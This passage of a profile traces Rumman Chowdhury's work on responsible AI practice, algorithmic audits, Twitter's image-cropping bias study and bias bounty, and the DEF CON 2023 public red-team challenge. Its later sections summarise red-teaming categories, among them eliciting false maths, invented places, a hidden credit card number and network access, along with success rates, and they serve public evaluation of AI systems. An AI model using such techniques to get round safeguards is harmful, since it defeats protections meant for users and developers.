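Chowdhury, Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang and Henriette Cramer studied what happened to people in the data scientist's position. Rakova worked at Accenture and at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together. Yang also worked at the Partnership, and Cramer was at Spotify. The four also wrote a version of the study for managers, *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice*, in MIT Sloan Management Review (2020).

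In late 2019 the team interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. They worked in law, engineering, product management, human resources and other functions, and 21 of them were in the United States. Fifteen had official roles in responsible AI. The other eleven volunteered on top of their normal jobs, and some had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews. Fourteen of the 26 worked on their projects alone.

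Rakova and colleagues grouped the answers under four questions that they think every organisation has to settle. For each question, they separated the most common practice from newer practices and from what interviewees hoped for.

| Question | Most common | Emerging | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When and how do we act? | After pressure from the press or regulators | Reviews before trouble starts | Company-wide ways to anticipate risks |
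| How do we measure success? | Revenue, clicks and ill-informed trade-offs with performance | Company-wide measures for evaluating responsible AI work | Results that include the effect on society |
| What internal structures do we rely on? | Unclear roles, with nobody accountable | Support added to existing structures | Responsible AI built into all product work |
| How do we resolve tensions? | Each person's own judgement, often at odds with team incentives | Rigid incentives that discourage people from raising problems | Decisions in line with the company's values |

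Each column is a step toward the goal in every row except the last, where the emerging practice moves companies away from it because formal incentives have replaced personal judgement and reward the wrong things. Engineers, for instance, earned credit for complicated solutions whether or not the problem needed one.

The interviews support much of what Chowdhury had been telling clients. Fear of bad publicity did prompt companies to act, and some interviewees used it deliberately, asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" One collected screenshots of a system's bad results and passed them around to win support. Some argued, much as she did with ethical debt, that fixing a problem before launch is cheaper than fixing it afterwards.

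Company leaders mostly gave no direction. Several interviewees thought that colleagues had listened to their concerns only because the interviewees were senior. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team saw ethical problems, but the managers made the decisions and "people weren't open for scrutinization". This is a more sympathetic picture of the cog in the machine than the one in the 2019 interview, because many of these people had taken responsibility but their employers had not given them the authority to go with it.

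### The veto

After the interviews, the team ran a workshop at a machine learning conference. They presented their early findings, split the audience into 13 groups of four to six, and gave each group a description of an imaginary AI company that followed the common practices. The groups then looked for changes that would reinforce one another.

This led to four recommendations. Companies should give people at every level the power to veto an AI system. They should combine pressure from insiders, who have the information, with pressure from outside critics, who needn't fear for their jobs. They should open channels between staff, leaders, boards and users, such as regular town halls. And they should plan these changes as a set, since few employees will speak frankly at a town hall without whistleblower protection.

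The veto is the boldest of the four. Several groups wanted a company to ask first whether it should use AI for the task at all, and to stop if the answer was no. Oversight committees, investors, board members and individual employees with whistleblower protections could each stop a project, and nobody could overrule them. Chowdhury's work for clients contains little like this. The fairness tool, the workshops and the comparison to brakes that let a car go faster are all meant for projects that go ahead in some form.

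The veto is also the least developed proposal. If dozens of people can each permanently stop a product, it may never launch, and the study proposes no remedy for a mistaken veto. The study names no company that had tried such a veto.

### How far the findings reach

The team used snowball sampling, interviewing their own contacts and then asking them to recommend others. This suits a subject that some interviewees called taboo at work, because people talk more freely to a friend of a colleague. But it doesn't reliably show how common anything is. Even in a random sample of 26, finding that eleven volunteer their time would be consistent with a true share of about 26 to 61 per cent. In a snowball sample, the true share could lie outside that range, since people tend to recommend others like themselves.

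Everyone in the study was also already doing this work, so the interviews did not cover companies where nobody was doing it, or people who had tried and quit before late 2019. The workshop does not independently confirm the findings, because its participants were enthusiasts who had just heard them. The study's third column lists wishes, and the study did not measure whether any practice made a product less harmful.

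The study can establish that certain obstacles exist and how they work. A lawyer, a product manager and an engineer at different companies described similar ones, so a single bad employer is unlikely to be the cause. A few interviewees spoke of stress from the work, and some had left their organisations by October 2020. In Partnership on AI's *Challenges for Responsible AI Practitioners and the Importance of Solidarity*, a co-author of the study connected this with events at Google, which had just fired Margaret Mitchell, a leader of its Ethical AI team, amid the dispute over its dismissal of her former colleague Timnit Gebru.

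Later research mostly agrees. Ali, Christin and colleagues, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled with launch schedules and with targets that ethics did not fit, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, more so if they came from marginalised groups. The 2025 interviews on fairness requirements similarly found that delivery deadlines often took priority over fairness. All three studies depend on what practitioners chose to tell an interviewer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies using three different methods would be.

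## Why did Chowdhury leave, and what carried over into audits and red-teaming?

Chowdhury left Accenture in November 2020 to found Parity, which sold software for algorithmic audits. An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an automated system for bias, legal violations or other harms. At Accenture, an audit could take months of back-and-forth between data scientists, lawyers and executives. She wanted to shorten that process, and Parity aimed to cut it to a few weeks, according to MIT Technology Review.

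In 2019, during Chowdhury's last years at Accenture, a Belgian public agency asked the firm to help check a model for distributing unemployment services. According to Tech Brew's *Algorithms Are Everywhere. How Are We Fighting Their Bias?*, the model used people's type of employment and time in a job to predict whether they would find work within six weeks. Those with the worst prospects got priority. Data scientists from both organisations found racial and gender bias, as expected, and also a bias against younger people with short work histories. A computer can compare scores across groups quickly, but auditors still need to learn how the agency will use the scores and what it would consider unfair.

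Parity's software was meant to shorten those conversations. It helped clients decide what an audit should look for, such as bias or breaches of the law, and then recommended ways to deal with the problem.

### Two months at Parity

About two months after Chowdhury founded Parity, Twitter hired her and her team, and Parity re-incorporated under new leadership. That was too little time to show whether its software could reduce months of work to weeks.

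Chowdhury may have been considering Twitter before Parity existed. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) dates her interviews there to around October 2020, a month before she left Accenture. She said she had not been looking for a job and that Parity was doing well. By her account, she made up her mind when her lead investor asked what she would want to have done five years from then, and she answered that she wanted to steer the young field of responsible AI in the right direction.

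Chowdhury told Tech Brew that her research into company practice while at Accenture had taught her to look for three things in an employer: access to its leaders, measures of success beyond money and user numbers, and a good response when something goes wrong. This helped her choose Twitter, which she thought had all three.

Liz O'Sullivan, who had co-founded the monitoring company Arthur, became Parity's chief executive. In November 2022 Parity completed an audit of Beamery, which makes AI recruitment software. Computer Weekly's *Parity AI talks about auditing recruitment algorithms for bias* describes the method. The auditors first asked whether AI suited the task, then interviewed people who built the system, used it or were affected by it. Next they examined the model from its training data to its live predictions and checked whether each input correlated with a protected trait.

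That last check resembles the first part of Accenture's fairness tool, but looking for proxies is common in the field, so it may not have come from there. O'Sullivan said that Parity had met potential clients whose measurements were fine but whose product was a bad use of AI. She did not give the results of the Beamery audit. According to AlleyWatch, she later ran Vera, a company whose software filters what goes into and comes out of AI models.

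Accenture's responsible AI practice continued to grow after Chowdhury left. In Leaders' *Responsible AI*, a 2025 interview, its chief responsible AI officer, Arnab Chakraborty, described a compliance programme covering all 779,000 employees. His sales argument resembled Chowdhury's. She used to compare safeguards to the brakes on a car, and he compared them to the safety checks before a flight. Accenture has a large market for this service, since by his figures 96 per cent of leaders thought managing AI risk should be a top priority but only 2 per cent of organisations had fully put responsible AI into operation.

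### The case against paid audits

By 2021 critics doubted that paid audits made algorithms fairer. In *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, Sloane pointed out that nobody had clearly defined an algorithmic audit. She warned that audits could become "toothless reputation polishers", or could lend respectability to products based on pseudoscience.

The hiring-software company HireVue became the standard example. It hired the auditing firm ORCAA amid criticism of its video interviews, and announced in January 2021 that its predictions worked "as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* found that the audit covered a single test for people early in their careers, and that ORCAA interviewed those affected but did not examine the code or training data. HireVue replied that it had published the report and stated its scope, and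 that ORCAA had asked for the narrow focus. O'Sullivan, then at Arthur, accused HireVue of turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing.

HireVue let people read the audit report, but confidentiality agreements covered almost all audits, so outsiders could not compare them. Many companies avoided audits altogether. Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, said lawyers told her that if she found a problem they couldn't fix, their company would lose "plausible deniability".

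Chowdhury agreed with much of this. She told The Markup that only 10 to 20 reputable firms offered such reviews, and that plenty of others would "call something an audit", build a nice website and take the money. She wanted standards, and said she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review the results before publication, though it is unclear whether she did so at Accenture or at Parity.

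The lack of standards was a problem for Parity's own sales pitch. Without an agreed list of what an audit must cover, a client can't tell whether an auditor who finished in three weeks instead of three months worked faster or checked less.

Laws so far cover only part of that list. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found that enforcement was weak. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers hiring software but generally lets the software's makers assess their own compliance. In Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, which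 would have made companies audit their algorithms and fix any bias, never came to a vote.

### Image cropping at Twitter

At Twitter, Chowdhury directed the Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team. She wrote a questionnaire that sorted the company's models into high, medium and low risk, after which her team would test them with the engineers responsible. She wanted the team to be "trusted consultants", much as at Accenture, but also expected it to change the products. She said she would be disappointed in a job that only involved publishing research.

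The team's best-known study was about the algorithm Twitter had used since 2018 to crop photographs for previews. A model trained on records of where people look first scored each point in a picture, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, noticed that the previews kept showing his face and cutting out a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own experiments, and Twitter promised to investigate.

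For *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) collected 4,073 photographs of celebrities. They placed random pairs of pictures side by side and recorded which person had the highest-scoring point, repeating this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. An unbiased algorithm would pick each group half the time.

The table combines their results with the summary in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The last column shows the lower share divided by the higher one, as in the 80 per cent rule.

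| Groups compared | Picked more often | Share of pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% | 0.75 |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% | 0.92 |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% | 0.57 |

The 80 per cent rule is meant for hiring, but it is useful here. The overall comparison by race passes, but the comparison between white and Black women fails. An auditor who checked race and gender only separately would have missed this. The margin of error of about one percentage point applies only to these photographs. The smallest group had 213 pictures, so another set of faces could have given somewhat different results.

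Part of the cause may have been that most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out, though Yee and colleagues called this explanation speculative. When they scored each picture separately before comparing them, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They found little support for another complaint, that the software focused on women's bodies. In a sample of 100 pictures of each sex, at most three crops missed the head, usually because the software focused on something like the number on a sports shirt.

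Always cropping around the highest score made small differences in score matter more. If one face scores 0.51 and another 0.49, every crop will be around the first face, even if thousands of people post the picture.

Yee and colleagues recommended that Twitter drop this kind of cropping rather than adjust the model until it treated every group equally, because even then people would have no say in how Twitter displayed them. Twitter began showing photographs of standard shapes in full. Accenture's fairness tool had offered clients ways to repair a model, whereas these researchers concluded that Twitter didn't need one.

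Chowdhury deserves limited credit for this. The researchers collected their data in November 2020, before she joined Twitter, and thanked her as a reviewer. She told Tech Brew that Twitter's initial response to the complaints "pre-dated me".

Another of her team's studies found that Twitter's ranked timeline amplified centre-right political content more than a chronological one did in most of the countries examined. Chowdhury told Ropes & Gray that this did not prove the algorithm was biased, because the result might have reflected what people were talking about in mid-2020. She was more careful here than in her 2018 remark about the fairness tool and "indirect causal links".

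### The bias bounty

In summer 2021 Twitter invited the public to find further problems with the cropping algorithm. It called this the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for finding bias in a system. Twitter modeled the contest on security bug bounties, in which companies reward people who report flaws in their software, and credited the security community in its announcement (Twitter, 2021).

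Chowdhury had the idea about three years earlier at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference. She was working for Accenture at the time, but hackers inspired it. She said Twitter was the first big technology company where she thought the leadership might agree to it. Once they did, her team had about four weeks to prepare.

Scoring was the hardest part because people disagree about what counts as harm, whereas a security flaw either lets someone in or doesn't. Entrants could earn extra points for explaining how a bias would hurt a community, for looking at more than one marginalised group, and for finding harms that affected many people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised much of the scheme but objected that rewarding harms that affected more people would discourage entrants from studying harms to smaller groups, such as trans people.

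The contest ran for a week and drew roughly 32 entries, most of them in the last few hours. Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize for showing that the algorithm favoured young, slim and light-skinned faces. He received $3,500 of the $7,000 total, according to Tech Brew. Other winners found that the algorithm rarely picked people in wheelchairs and that it favoured English text over Arabic. Yee's study had tested only race and gender, so these findings were new. Chowdhury later said that some winners weren't programmers.

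The risk to Twitter was modest, since it had already published the code and largely stopped using the algorithm. But the headlines were about a racist algorithm rather than the company's openness, which probably didn't encourage other companies to try something similar.

Audits by outsiders had also influenced Chowdhury. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, which tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They found that products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ worked better on men and on lighter skin, and they named the companies. While at Accenture, Chowdhury showed this work to a cosmetics company that wanted to use AI to match foundation to customers' skin. The company decided against the investment because it feared losing darker-skinned customers, so her advice stopped at least one project, although for a commercial reason.

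Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme, but Twitter laid off her and her team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. She told Wired that people mistook ethics teams for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when they were doing scientific work (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2023). Her three tests were a reasonable way to judge Twitter in 2020, but they all depended on who ran the company.

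### DEF CON, 2023

Chowdhury continued the work outside large companies. In autumn 2022 she ran a bounty in which entrants built image classifiers and tried to make them less biased. With Jutta Williams, who had worked on the Twitter contest, she founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI.

In August 2023, Chowdhury's nonprofit Humane Intelligence joined SeedAI and AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, to run the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON. Red-teaming means probing an AI system for failures and harmful outputs so that people can record and fix them. AI companies usually did this privately, with experts they had picked. At DEF CON, anyone at the conference could spend 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops testing chatbots from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

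Participants chose among 21 challenges based on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They might try to make a chatbot get a sum wrong, describe a place that doesn't exist or call one group of people less valuable than another. They submitted successful attempts to judges for points. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* counts 2,244 people and 17,469 conversations, while a biography of Chowdhury, CNAS's *Dr. Rumman Chowdhury*, puts the number of hackers at 4,000. The participants included 220 community college students and others the organisers brought in from groups that technology companies seldom consult.

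Chowdhury led the design of the challenges, but the event had several origins. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, said it followed a prototype Cattell had designed that March. Chowdhury told Ropes & Gray that she was borrowing structure from information security.

Accenture's "break your toy" workshops, where participants imagined abusing a product they had just sketched, were more like the DEF CON event than the fairness tool was. The tool was similar in that Accenture had meant it for people who weren't experienced coders, but they were a client's own staff checking the client's own model, while at DEF CON strangers tested products that belonged to somebody else. Any link between DEF CON and either the workshops or the tool is a guess.

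The organisers published their results in April 2024. ITPro Today reported that judges accepted 76 per cent of submissions in the challenge on faulty maths, 61 per cent on invented geography and 45 per cent on false legal information. More than half of the submissions that tried to extract a hidden credit card number or access a fictitious company's network also succeeded. Success rates were much lower for attempts to get a chatbot to excuse human rights abuses (20 per cent) or call a group less valuable (24 per cent).

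These percentages can help compare topics, but they don't measure how often chatbots fail. Participants made only 2,702 submissions, so most conversations never reached a judge, and people presumably submitted the ones they thought had worked. The comparison suggests that developers had done more to prevent offensive answers than wrong ones.

The chatbots often accepted a false claim in a question. One participant asked how being the world's biggest iron producer affected Qatar's role in the economy, and the chatbot wrote about the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Qatar is not a significant iron producer. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming what ordinary users already believe.

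The data had other limits. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the records did not identify which company had made each model. Some developers had supplied research models with little safety training, and others complete products with extra safeguards. Buyers and developers therefore cannot use the results to compare the safety of particular chatbots. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) noted that the event also covered only text, not images, audio or video.

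The report's independence is also open to question. Its five authors included employees of Google and Cohere, which had both supplied models, and the organisers sent it to their corporate, government and civil society partners for review before publication. The authors said they had worked independently, and a review does not give a company a veto. Still, Chowdhury had turned down paid audits over a similar condition. The difference may be that these companies were giving outsiders access voluntarily.

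A second challenge at DEF CON in August 2024 addressed some of these problems. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants had to show that the model's documentation needed to change, for instance because it failed to disclose a hazard. A panel from the developer's safety programme then ruled on each report and paid for the successful ones. The event was smaller than the first, but somebody was responsible for responding to the hackers' findings. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the event's attention to process and rigour a step in the right direction.

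Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that public testing should go beyond technical stress tests and address the unequal power between companies and the people their systems affect. At DEF CON the public could find faults, but the companies still decided which models to offer and what to fix.

### Humane Intelligence since then

In November 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's government ran a red-teaming event about Asian cultures and languages. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) explains that most earlier efforts had focused on the West. A tester who doesn't know a region's stereotypes can easily miss them in a chatbot's answer.

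Humane Intelligence split in 2025, when Chowdhury stepped down as head of the non-profit and formed a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, under the same name. Mala Kumar became the non-profit's interim executive director, according to Humane Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones*. The similar names have caused confusion, and a newspaper interview in February 2026 still described Chowdhury as chief executive of the non-profit.

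Humane Intelligence closed its last self-hosted bias bounty in November 2025. In early 2026 the non-profit was raising money and offering red-teaming events as a paid service. It planned to move its bounties to Zindi, a platform for data science competitions, and to release its testing software for anyone to use.

Chowdhury's company builds tools for evaluating generative AI. She is still dissatisfied with existing tools, and on Future Around & Find Out she called the benchmarks that accompany new models "basically spelling tests". She also said in *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety* (Dasgupta, 2026) that companies' commitments do not survive corporate or political change.
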